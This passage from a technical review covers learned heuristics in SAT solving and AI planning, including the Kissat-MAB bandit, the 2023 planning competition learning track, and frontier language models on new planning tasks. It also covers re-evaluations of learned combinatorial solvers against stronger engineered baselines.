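They tested the rule in a version of MiniSat, which they call MapleSAT, on 1,975 instances from the competitions of 2009 to 2014, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. MapleSAT solved 1,179 instances with VSIDS, 1,212 with the basic learning rule, and 1,279 with the full rule. Two thirds of the gain came from the refinements, which encode expert knowledge about SAT solving. In the stronger solver CryptoMiniSat, replacing VSIDS with the full rule raised the total from 1,298 to 1,357. Lingeling, an engineered solver that uses VSIDS, still solved more, with 1,371.

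According to *A New Rewarding Mechanism for Branching Heuristic in SAT Solvers*, a solver with learning-rate branching won the gold medal in the main application track of the 2016 contest. The solver, MapleCOMSPS, also won medals in 2017. It combined learned branching with VSIDS, so its medals are evidence for the combination and not for the learned rule alone.

### A bandit that switches between rules

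Kissat-MAB, the 2021 winner, automates such a mixture, using VSIDS and CHB as its two rules. Liang, Ganesh and colleagues proposed CHB in *Exponential Recency Weighted Average Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, slightly before learning-rate branching, which it closely resembles. CHB uses the same kind of update, but its reward is higher the more recently the variable was involved in a conflict.

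Cherif and colleagues treat the choice between the two rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find which slot machine pays best. At each restart the solver picks one rule and uses it until the next restart. The reward for that interval is the base-2 logarithm of the number of decisions, divided by the number of different variables decided. It is high when the solver reaches conflicts after setting only a few variables.

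One method for picking the rule, UCB1, computes this value for both and takes the higher:

average reward + √(4 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of the current run and *n* is how often the solver has used the rule. Suppose that after ten runs VSIDS has an average reward of 0.30 over six runs and CHB has 0.25 over four. For run 11, VSIDS gets 0.30 + 1.26 = 1.56 and CHB gets 0.25 + 1.55 = 1.80. The solver picks CHB because it has used that rule less often. If the run then makes 256 decisions on 20 variables, the reward is 8/20 = 0.40, and CHB's average rises to 0.28. After thousands of restarts the second term becomes small, so the choice depends mainly on the average rewards.

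Cherif and colleagues compared several ways of choosing in Kissat, on 1,200 instances from 2018 to 2020 with a limit of 5,000 seconds:

| Choice of branching rule | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Always VSIDS (default Kissat) | 778 |
| Always CHB | 777 |
| Random choice at each restart | 799 |
| Alternating at each restart | 805 |
| UCB1 | 808 |
| MOSS | 815 |
| Virtual best solver of VSIDS and CHB | 823 |

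MOSS is a variant of UCB1 that adds the exploration term only for a rule that has had less than its equal share of runs. Kissat with MOSS solved 37 more instances than default Kissat. Alternating between the two rules accounted for 27 of these, and learning which rule to use added the other ten. The virtual best solver solved only eight more instances than MOSS, so there is little room to improve by choosing better between the same two rules.

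### Why solvers kept the small learners

According to Cherif and colleagues, by 2021 practically every CDCL solver in recent competitions used a variant of VSIDS or CHB. The bandit also spread to other solvers. *PL-PRS-BVA-KISSAT in SAT Competition 2024* (Saoudi, Lejemble and colleagues, 2024) describes a parallel solver with Kissat-MAB as its core, and *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the main-track winner. Cherif and Li are still refining the method to account for the different lengths of runs between restarts.

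NeuroBack and the bandit solved similar numbers of extra instances, so that measure alone doesn't explain why developers adopted the bandit. The bandit adds a few arithmetic operations per restart, works on formulas of any size that the solver can load, and needs no training data. The networks also face a harder prediction problem than the bandit, which learns during the run and gets all its feedback from the formula it has to solve. Selsam and Bjørner call the 2018 competition set extremely unfavourable to machine learning, because its problems range from Bitcoin mining to student timetables and none come from the distribution they trained on.

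## Contests and benchmarks: learned planners, then language models, against classical planners

Learned methods are better suited to planning domains than to the mixed formulas of a SAT competition. Every delivery task uses the same actions (load, unload and drive), however many towns and parcels it contains, so a learned planner can train on small deliveries and then attempt large ones. Researchers usually compare learned planners with the classical planner LAMA, which has to work on any domain without training.

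### How LAMA searches

One of LAMA's two estimates uses the delete relaxation, the simplified world from the delivery example, where actions never remove facts. LAMA quickly constructs a plan for that world, which may not be the shortest, and counts its actions. The other estimate counts the remaining landmarks, the subgoals that every plan must reach. In the delivery task, the truck must be in B, the parcel must be in the truck, and the parcel must be in A. LAMA looks for landmarks before the search by working backwards from the goal. For example, only unloading can put the parcel in A, so the parcel must first be in the truck.

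LAMA keeps a separate queue of states for each estimate and alternates between the queues, so it can still make progress when one estimate is misleading. It also favours actions that appear in the relaxed plan, such as driving to B instead of C. According to Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, the 2011 version starts with greedy searches, which consider only the estimated distance to the goal. It then looks for shorter plans with weighted A*, which also considers the number of actions taken so far.

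Sometimes neither estimate helps. In Spanner, a standard test domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners on the way and tightens loose nuts at the far end. Each spanner breaks after one use, but in the simplified world nothing breaks, so one spanner is enough for all the nuts. Suppose there are two nuts and two spanners, and the worker already holds one spanner. Walking past the other improves the estimate and picking it up doesn't, even though the task is impossible without it. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux observe in *Return to Tradition* (2024) that LAMA's search on Spanner is close to blind.

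### Learning a policy or a heuristic

A policy chooses the next action directly, without a search. In *Action Schema Networks*, Hao, Toyer and colleagues (2023) describe ASNets (action schema networks), the neural networks they entered in a planning contest. The layers of an ASNet alternate between actions and facts. The delivery task with three towns and one parcel has 12 possible actions and 7 facts, so each action layer has 12 units and each fact layer has 7. The unit for loading the parcel in B connects to the facts that this action needs or changes: the parcel is in B, the truck is in B, and the parcel is in the truck.

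Within a layer, all load actions share one set of weights, as do all unload actions and all drive actions. A task with ten towns and ten parcels has 290 actions and 120 facts, but the network needs no new weights for it, so it can be trained on small tasks and run on large ones.

ASNets learn by imitation, much like the branching networks, and the contest version imitated the first, fast stage of LAMA. The trained network gives every applicable action a probability, and at each step the planner executes the most probable one until it reaches the goal. To avoid loops such as loading and unloading the same parcel forever, Hao and colleagues' planner never repeats an action in the same state, and stops if it has no untried actions left.

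A learned heuristic replaces the planner's distance estimate but keeps its search. The four-action delivery plan provides five training examples, because its states are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 actions from the goal. The relaxed estimate for the start is 3 because it leaves out the truck's return trip. A model trained on enough small deliveries could learn to include that trip, or in Spanner to compare the number of spanners with the number of nuts. If the estimate is wrong, the search can still go back and try other actions. But the planner computes the estimate for every state it considers, which can mean millions of calls to the model, while a policy needs one call per action in the plan.

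### The 2023 learning track

The International Planning Competition has a track for planners that learn. In earlier editions, entrants trained their own planners and submitted the results. In 2023, entrants submitted a program that had to learn without human help, and the organisers ran it on ten domains (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). The domains included stacking blocks (Blocksworld), running a lift (Miconic), pushing boxes (Sokoban) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack).

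For each domain, the program trained on about 99 easy tasks and was tested on 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard ones. The hard tasks were much larger than any in training. In Blocksworld, easy tasks had 5 to 30 blocks and hard ones had 160 to 500, according to Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) in *IPC 2023*. Every program ran on one processor core with no graphics processor. It had 24 hours and 32 gigabytes of memory to train on each domain, and 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes to solve each test task. Under the IPC's published rules, a planner that produced an invalid plan lost credit for all its tasks in that domain, and a planner that produced invalid plans in more than one domain was disqualified.

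A solved task earned up to one point, depending on the length of the plan. A plan twice as long as the organisers' reference plan earned half a point. Six teams entered, but one program, NPGP, failed to learn anything in the test domains. These are the scores of the others and of three baselines, out of a possible 900:

| Planner | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward Stone Soup | Baseline: a portfolio of engineered planners | 574.1 |
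| LAMA | Baseline | 517.6 |
| GOFAI (winner) | Learns which actions a plan is likely to need, then runs an engineered planner | 508.5 |
| HUZAR | Uses a graph network to narrow down the actions, then runs LAMA | 467.0 |
| Fast Downward with SMAC | Baseline: parameters tuned for each domain | 445.7 |
| Vanir | Learns rules that divide a task into smaller ones | 342.6 |
| Muninn | Learns a neural distance estimate | 226.3 |
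| ASNets | Learns a neural policy | 29.1 |

The winner scored below LAMA, which had no training on these domains. GOFAI's only large advantage over LAMA was in Floortile, where robots must paint a floor without blocking their own way. It scored 34.4 points there to LAMA's 12.0. Both leading entrants use learning to shrink the task and leave the solving to engineered software. Vanir produced usable rules in only five domains, but it matched LAMA in those, with 342.6 points to 340.2.

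Neural networks were at a disadvantage because they had to run without graphics processors. The organisers cancelled a version of the contest that allowed them because only Muninn's developers wanted to enter. But hardware alone doesn't explain the gap, because in a later test by Chen and colleagues, a version of Muninn running on a graphics processor solved 365 of the 900 tasks, while LAMA solved 557 on an ordinary processor.

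ASNets failed mainly because of programming errors. One made the planner confuse different states, another made it overlook possible actions, and a third stopped it from reading tasks with more than 16,384 facts. When Hao and colleagues fixed these errors and repeated the test, ASNets solved 268 tasks instead of 40 and its score rose to 214.3, still less than half of LAMA's.

Training was also slow. In 24 hours the program got through at most 52 training tasks in any domain. In Childsnack it reached only the first 12, which have at most two children each. Every test task has at least four, and the planner solved none of them. More time might not have helped much, since three days of training on Blocksworld raised the number of training tasks used only from 30 to 34. Hao and colleagues found that the program spent much of its time overfitting to tasks it had already seen.

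### Better learned heuristics since 2024

Chen and colleagues got better results by replacing the neural network with a much simpler model. Their planner, WL-GOOSE, represents a state as a graph of its objects, its facts and the facts required by the goal. Each node starts with a colour that stands for its type, such as "goal not yet reached". In each of four rounds, the node gets a new colour based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. The planner then counts how often each colour has occurred. In Blocksworld, one count is the number of blocks that are correctly on the table and have the right block on top. A regression model uses these counts to predict the distance to the goal. Fitting the model takes less than 15 seconds, excluding the time needed to find optimal plans for the training tasks.

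WL-GOOSE solved 502 of the 900 test tasks in the 2023 contest. The same kind of greedy search solved 430 with the relaxed-plan estimate, so learning improved the heuristic. LAMA solved 557, probably because it combines this estimate with landmarks and other search techniques. In Spanner, WL-GOOSE solved 73 tasks and LAMA 30, but in Transport, where several trucks deliver packages across a road network, WL-GOOSE solved 29 and LAMA 66. Chen and colleagues explain that four rounds of colouring are too few to capture long routes on a map. Like message-passing networks, the procedure also cannot detect rings and triangles. Features based on pairs of nodes can distinguish more states, but with them the planner solved only 328 tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to poorer generalization.

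Neural heuristics, like learned branching, are slow to compute. In *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023), graph networks explored fewer states on Sokoban than a blind search but performed worse because each estimate took too long. In optimal planning, the heuristic must never overestimate the distance. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) reports the same outcome there against two faster engineered heuristics on every domain, even though the network ran on part of an H100 graphics processor. Language models can avoid these network calls by writing heuristics as ordinary code, as in *LeanPlan* (2026) and *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026).

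Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a graph network without plans from another planner. Their method, GSP, runs weighted A* on the training tasks with the network's current estimates, uses the results to improve the network, and repeats this for 12 hours. The trained network can serve as a policy or guide a search. Aichmüller and colleagues also list published results for Distincter, a planner by Bai and colleagues that uses a graph network both to estimate distances and to recognize states that are equivalent. These are the percentages of the 2023 test tasks that each planner solved:

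| Domain | LAMA | GSP as a policy | GSP with search | Distincter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 100 | 79 | 98 |
| Childsnack | 40 | 41 | 29 | 71 |
| Ferry | 78 | 87 | 77 | 92 |
| Floortile | 13 | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Miconic | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Rovers | 79 | 24 | 11 | 47 |
| Satellite | 100 | 61 | 33 | 53 |
| Sokoban | 44 | 14 | 32 | 36 |
| Spanner | 33 | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| Transport | 77 | 73 | 57 | 56 |
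| All | 62.5 | 62.0 | 47.1 | 65.5 |

By this measure the GSP policy roughly equals LAMA, and Distincter is slightly ahead. The GSP policy was trained on Blocksworld tasks with fewer than 30 blocks and solved one with 488. But LAMA remains far better in the Rovers and Satellite domains, which Aichmüller and colleagues attribute to distinctions that message-passing networks can't make. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because GSP was limited to 10,000 states or an hour per task, whichever came first, and the Distincter figures come from a separate publication. Stone Soup, another engineered planner, beat LAMA by 56 points on these domains in the 2023 contest.

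Surprisingly, adding a search made GSP worse in eight of the ten domains. Some tasks have so many possible actions, almost 47 million at the start of the hardest Childsnack task, that even a good heuristic can't keep the search small. A search also has to compare states with each other, and the network is worse at that than at ranking the actions available in one state, which is all a policy needs.

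### Language models that could not plan

Distincter and GSP train a separate model for each domain. A language model can attempt a planning task without such training by reading the PDDL files and writing out a plan. Until recently, these attempts mostly failed. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 concluded that language models cannot plan reliably, even on easy tasks. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a common test, have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. Performance collapsed almost completely when researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones, which suggested that the models were relying on familiar words. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can help with planning, but only alongside a program that checks their plans.

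Goebel and Zips found some progress in 2025 when they gave nine language models 93 tasks from the planning competitions of 2000 to 2014. The best two, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4 percent. Fast Downward, running LAMA's search with a limit of ten minutes per task, failed on only two tasks. The models did well at stacking blocks and running lifts but struggled with tidying a house and mixing drinks, where a robot has to keep track of its hands, glasses and shakers. The tasks had been public for more than a decade, so the models may have solved some of them from memory.

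### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first posted it in November 2025 and extended it to newer models in 2026. They took eight of the ten domains from the 2023 learning track and generated 45 new tasks for each, in the same range of sizes as the contest's test set. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps.

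Each language model received the PDDL files, example tasks with plans from two other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not run code or use other tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The engineered planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per task. They included LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu (best at finding short plans) and DecStar (best at finding plans quickly).

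| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
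| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best engineered planner, and GPT-5 solved one more than LAMA. Among earlier models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and Seipp also helped to develop Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

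Gemini's lead depends on two domains. In Childsnack and Spanner it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and in the other six together it solved 25 fewer. Both domains have simple strategies that work at any size. In Spanner, the worker only has to pick up enough spanners on the way to the gate, which is easy to see from the description, but the delete relaxation doesn't capture it. Sokoban has no such strategy, because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later, and the engineered planners can search through the alternatives. Miconic also has a simple strategy, but Gemini failed on nine tasks there that all three engineered planners solved, possibly because some of the plans are very long.

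The engineered planners also have different strengths. Picking the best of the three for each domain after seeing the results would give 253 solved tasks, more than Gemini, but a selector like Delfi would have to pick in advance.

Corrêa and colleagues did not include learned planners, but their results can be roughly compared with Distincter's published ones. LAMA solved 57 percent of the new tasks and 56 percent of the original test tasks in the same eight domains, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. Distincter's results average 64 percent on the original tasks, compared with 65 percent for Scorpion Maidu and 68 percent for Gemini on the new ones. Learned planners had thus come close to the same level, using a separate model for each domain.

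### Names, memory and chance

Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names of actions, objects and facts with random strings to test how much the language models depend on meaningful names. This makes no difference to an engineered planner. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens (text generated before answering) and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536.

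Even on new tasks, a model may be using strategies it remembers for a familiar domain. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure without the names, but never identified the other four domains. Without the names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the good results, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognize. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini does more than recall known domains, though a model may use something it remembers without mentioning it.

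The obfuscated results also give an idea of how much chance affects the scores. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks without meaningful names than with them, although removing the names should make tasks harder, if it has any effect. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could partly be luck. The results are better evidence that the best language models have caught up with strong planners on these domains than that they are ahead.

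### Cost and guarantees

The engineered planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while language models need large clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the tasks, takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, even when they solve as many tasks. The two sides didn't get the same amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks a planner could solve with as much as a language model uses. An engineered planner would be the obvious choice for a company that plans thousands of similar deliveries a day, but a language model is more attractive for an occasional task on which the usual heuristics fail.

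A language model may also return an invalid plan, and under the contest's rules it would then lose its credit for the whole domain. Checking the plan with VAL before submitting it avoids this penalty, but VAL can't find a plan that the model has missed. An engineered planner with a complete search will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory.

The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required towers, which always works but can take many unnecessary steps. Finding a shortest plan and proving that no shorter one exists is much harder. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at this task.

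## Re-evaluations against stronger baselines

Many claims that a learned method beats engineered solvers are based on weaker comparisons than Corrêa and colleagues' test of language models on new planning tasks. Several research groups have repeated these weaker comparisons with stronger baselines, mostly on graph and routing problems. The learned methods usually lost their lead, though a few kept it.

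### How a comparison can favour the learned method

A reported number can be correct but misleading because of what the researchers compared, and this happens in at least six ways. The figures in these examples are invented, except for the effect of tuning CPLEX.

- Old or untuned baseline: tuning made CPLEX about four times faster on Hutter and colleagues' lot-sizing problems. A learned method that is twice as fast as the default settings would therefore be only half as fast as the tuned solver. (BenLOC guards against this by using the best single setting as a baseline.)
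- Unequal hardware: a network takes 10 seconds on a graphics processor and a solver takes 100 on one core. If the graphics processor costs $2 an hour and the core costs 5 cents, the network is ten times faster but costs four times as much per problem.
- Training time left out: a network needs 40 seconds per problem and the solver needs 100. If training took 48 hours, the network saves time overall only after 2,880 problems.
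- Small synthetic instances: a problem with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million combinations. A program can try them all almost at once, so matching the best solver means little.
- Different tasks or stopping times: a solver finds the best solution after 5 seconds and spends another 595 proving that it is the best. A network that finds the same solution in 10 seconds without a proof looks 60 times faster but took twice as long to find it. If the solver needs 15 seconds to find its first solution, a limit of 10 seconds turns it into a failure.
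- Relative gaps: the best known plan costs $1,000,000, the solver's plan $1,000,500 and the learned method's plan $1,000,100. The gap is 80 percent smaller, but the plan is only 0.04 percent cheaper.

Weak baselines are common in at least one other field with strong engineered solvers. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. The share may differ for SAT or mixed-integer solvers. The choice of baseline is also central to the dispute over chip placement.

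### A greedy rule against a graph neural network

In 2022 Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a graph neural network for problems such as maximum independent set (choosing as many points as possible with no two linked). They concluded that the network matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) objected that Schuetz and his colleagues had compared the network with only one algorithm on this problem. That algorithm dates from 1992 and takes about 7.5 times as long when the graph doubles in size.

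Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi used a much simpler baseline, a greedy rule that repeatedly takes the point with the fewest links and deletes it and its neighbours. In a chain of five points, A–B–C–D–E, the rule starts at one end and takes A, C and E, which is the largest possible set. Random selection might start with B and end with only two points.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi ran the rule on random graphs in which every point has either three links or five. With five links, it found sets 6 percent larger than the network's. On graphs with a million points, it was more than 10,000 times faster on a laptop than the network was in the published results. They argue that a new method should at least beat this rule before anyone takes it seriously, since several standard algorithms do even better than the rule.

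Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, improved their results with two small changes, a different type of network layer and a higher penalty for choosing linked points. On graphs with three links per point, the network then reached about 94.7 percent of the theoretical upper bound, matching the greedy rule. A small gap remained on graphs with five links per point. They also simplified a slow final check, and the total running time then grew more slowly with graph size than the greedy rule's.

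The network had thus been poorly configured, but the improved version only ties with the greedy rule on the easier of the two graph types. Simulated annealing, a decades-old engineered search method, reaches 98.4 percent of the same bound. The network's running time grows more slowly with graph size than the greedy rule's, but the network would be faster only on sufficiently large graphs.

Schuetz and colleagues also argue that sparse graphs, where each point has few links, suit greedy rules. In a second reply, to a similar criticism by Boettcher, they cite their results on graph colouring, where their networks outperformed greedy algorithms on dense graphs. If density explains the difference, learned methods should catch up as graphs become denser.

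### Random numbers in place of the network

Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, examined another solver for independent sets, published by Li, Chen and Koltun in 2018. It works like this:

1. A network gives every undecided point a probability of belonging to a large independent set.
2. The solver accepts points in order of probability and excludes their neighbours, until the next point on the list is one it has already excluded.
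3. It stores this partial solution in a queue. Later it takes a partial solution from the queue and calls the network again for the points that are still undecided.

The solver also borrows two techniques from KaMIS, an engineered program for this problem. The first, reduction, shrinks the graph without losing the best solution. For example, a point with only one link, such as A in the chain, is always safe to take. The second, local search, then improves a finished solution by swapping a few points.

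Böther and colleagues rewrote the solver and replaced the network's output with random numbers. These are the average sizes of the sets it found:

| Test graphs | Network alone | Network with KaMIS techniques | Random numbers with KaMIS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 700–800 points | 37.13 | 43.90 | 44.02 |
| Vertex-cover benchmark | 37.20 | 44.35 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS contest graphs | 57.68 | 76.49 | 76.51 |

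The random numbers did no worse than the trained network. The last column also includes two changes to how the solver manages its queue, but these made the results worse when Böther and colleagues tried them with the network alone, so they probably don't mask any contribution by the network. The good results came from the KaMIS techniques. Selsam and Bjørner got a similar result when they tested NeuroCore against random scores on competition problems.

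One learned method, Learning What to Defer by Ahn, Seo and Shin, did better. It uses reinforcement learning and can add several points to the set in each step. Böther and colleagues found that its solutions were competitive with those of the other solvers, and that its network was responsible for their quality.

### More computing power for the learned methods

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested newer methods under conditions that should have favoured learning. They trained each network on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs and gave it up to 96 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. One method could use four A100s. ReduMIS, the stronger of two versions of KaMIS, ran on one CPU thread for at most 24 hours.

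These are the average set sizes on random graphs. DIFUSCO uses a diffusion model, as many image generators do, and LTFT builds the set one point at a time.

| Points | Average links per point | Greedy rule | ReduMIS | Learning What to Defer | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29.25 | 30.50 | 30.38 | 28.62 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 |
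| 1,000 | 100 | 60.63 | 66.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 451.88 | 493.13 | 473.25 | 449.00 | 413.38 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.63 | 201.50 | 190.75 | 184.00 | 171.38 |

DIFUSCO's sets are only 0.8 percent smaller than those of ReduMIS in the test on 100 points, but they are 15 percent smaller on the largest and densest graphs in the table, where the greedy rule also beats DIFUSCO. So density did not help the learned methods here, although Wu and colleagues tested different networks on a different problem from the graph colouring that Schuetz and colleagues cite.

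LTFT's results are close to the greedy rule's because it mostly learned to make the same choices. On most of the random graphs with at least 30 links per point, it took a point with the fewest links, as the greedy rule does, in more than 85 percent of its steps.

Learning What to Defer beats the greedy rule in every row, which supports Böther and colleagues' finding that the method's network contributes something to its results. But on one group of harder graphs with 800 to 1,200 points, it found sets averaging 32.6 points, compared with 39.2 for the greedy rule and 43.0 for ReduMIS.

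Graphics processors can help with this problem even without learning. iSCO, a sampling method that runs on one without a trained model, came within 1 percent of ReduMIS in every row of the table, though it ran out of memory on dense graphs with 10,000 points. Adding local search also improved the learned methods, but not enough. On graphs with 3,000 points and 30 links per point, it raised DIFUSCO's average from 413 to 443, still below the greedy rule's 452.

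Wu and colleagues also tested graphs from real social and scientific networks. The greedy rule nearly matched ReduMIS on them, so such graphs are too easy for distinguishing a good solver from a simple one.

### Larger and more realistic instances

Evaluations of learned routing methods often use small, randomly generated maps. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a project at Carnegie Mellon University, instead tested 16 learned solvers on instances from contests and public libraries, covering eight problems that include routing, scheduling and facility location. Each solver had one hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural solvers also had a graphics processor. A solver's score is its gap to the best known solution, capped at 100 percent, and a solver that returns no valid solution scores 100.

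Results were particularly bad for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. LEHD, a neural solver, had a published gap of 0.72 percent on a standard benchmark. On Feng and colleagues' easy set, which has 1,002 to 18,512 cities, its gap was 10 percent, compared with 0.03 percent for LKH-3, an engineered solver. On the hard set, which goes up to ten million cities, LEHD's gap was 77 percent. That figure reflects both poor routes and missing ones. LEHD adds one city at a time, so it would need ten million steps for the largest instance and could not finish within the hour.

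Graph type can cause difficulty as well as size. Feng and colleagues trained networks on the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect certain points of a graph with the smallest total edge weight, using other points as optional intermediate stops. The networks learned quickly to predict which intermediate points the best solution uses when edge weights were distances on a flat map, but made no progress on other graphs. Most tests of learned routing use flat maps, so their results may not carry over to problems without that structure.

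Feng and colleagues also removed the network from two methods to see what remained. These are the average gaps on the easy sets:

| Problem | Engineered part alone | With the network | Strongest engineered solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20.09% (2-opt) | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 0.03% (LKH-3) |
| Facility location | 6.50% (SCIP) | 3.22% (Gasse and colleagues' network in SCIP) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

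The networks did contribute here. DIFUSCO removed about four fifths of the gap left by 2-opt, a simple method that replaces two links of a route with two others whenever this makes the route shorter. Gasse and colleagues' branching network halved SCIP's gap on problems with 1,000 possible sites, so it kept its advantage over SCIP on outside instances. Gurobi's gap is zero partly because Feng and colleagues used Gurobi to compute the reference solutions for facility location. Still, both networks improved a fairly weak starting point and stayed well behind the strongest solver. It remains open whether they could improve a strong starting point.

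The best results against engineered solvers came from language models that write and revise a solver program. A program written by Self-Refine beat KaMIS on the easy independent-set instances. One written by FunSearch beat HGS, a leading engineered solver, on hard vehicle-routing problems with 3,000 to 30,000 customers. Both programs combine well-known techniques, such as reductions and local search.

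HGS may not be the strongest baseline at that size. The ten instances come from a 2019 paper by Arnold and colleagues on very large routing problems, and Feng and colleagues did not include that paper's method. The language-model systems also performed inconsistently. They fell far behind on the travelling salesman problem, which is closely related to vehicle routing, and FunSearch's gap averaged 20 percent across all eight problems.

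### Where CoCo-MILP's 68.12 percent comes from

*CoCo-MILP* (Pu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a solution gap up to 68.12 percent smaller than that of "traditional solvers". Its network predicts the value of each yes-or-no variable in a mixed-integer program, and Gurobi then searches only among solutions close to the prediction.

The main comparison is with Gurobi alone. Both versions had 1,000 seconds per problem, and Pu and colleagues measured the gap from the best solution Gurobi found in an hour. These are averages over 100 test problems per family. Higher values are better in auctions but worse in the other families.

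| Family | Gurobi, one hour | Gurobi, 1,000 s | CoCo-MILP, 1,000 s | Reduction in gap | Improvement in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions | 97,524.37 | 97,228.93 | 97,338.64 | 37.1% | 0.11% |
| Set covering | 125.05 | 125.21 | 125.06 | 93.8% | 0.12% |
| Item placement | 11.16 | 11.43 | 11.26 | 63.0% | 1.5% |
| Workload assignment | 703.05 | 703.47 | 703.14 | 78.6% | 0.05% |

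None of the four reductions is 68.12 percent, but their average is 68.125 percent, so the "up to" in the claim seems to be a mistake. The largest reduction is 93.8 percent, which corresponds to a cost of 125.06 instead of 125.21.

According to the appendices of the longer version, *CoCo-MILP* (2025), Gurobi ran on a single thread, although it can use many. It also ran with the same settings for every family, while Pu and colleagues tuned three search parameters of their own method for each family. With SCIP in place of Gurobi, the network reduced the gap by only about 4 to 24 percent. On 15 problems from MIPLIB, CoCo-MILP found a better solution than Gurobi on six, an equally good one on seven and a worse one on two, where its objective values were 2 to 3 percent higher.

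CoCo-MILP still found better solutions on average than Gurobi alone in all four problem families when both had the same time on one thread. Without retraining, it also reduced the gap by 61 percent on larger auctions and by 45 percent on larger set-covering problems. Even a 0.1 percent improvement can matter, since it would save $1 million for a company with costs of $1 billion. But when Gurobi alone had an hour, 3.6 times as long, it found better solutions than CoCo-MILP in every family, so users who can wait that long do not need the network.

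### Checking a claim

A reader can check most such claims from the paper's own tables and appendices:

1. Find the values behind the headline percentage and work out the difference in cost, seconds or problems solved.
2. Look up the baseline's version, settings, number of threads and time limit. Then check recent contests or public benchmarks for a stronger solver, which may be a specialized program such as LKH-3 or KaMIS.
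3. Look for a very simple method in the results, such as a greedy rule, and for a version of the new method with random numbers in place of the network. If either does as well, the learning contributed little.
4. Compare the training problems with the test problems. If both come from the same generator, look for results on larger problems and on a public library.
5. Add up the computation on both sides, including training and tuning, and estimate how many problems a user would have to solve before the method pays off.
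6. Check whether both methods had the same task, including any proof, and how the averages treat runs that found no solution.
7. Search for independent tests and for replies from the original researchers.

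## The dispute over reinforcement learning for chip placement

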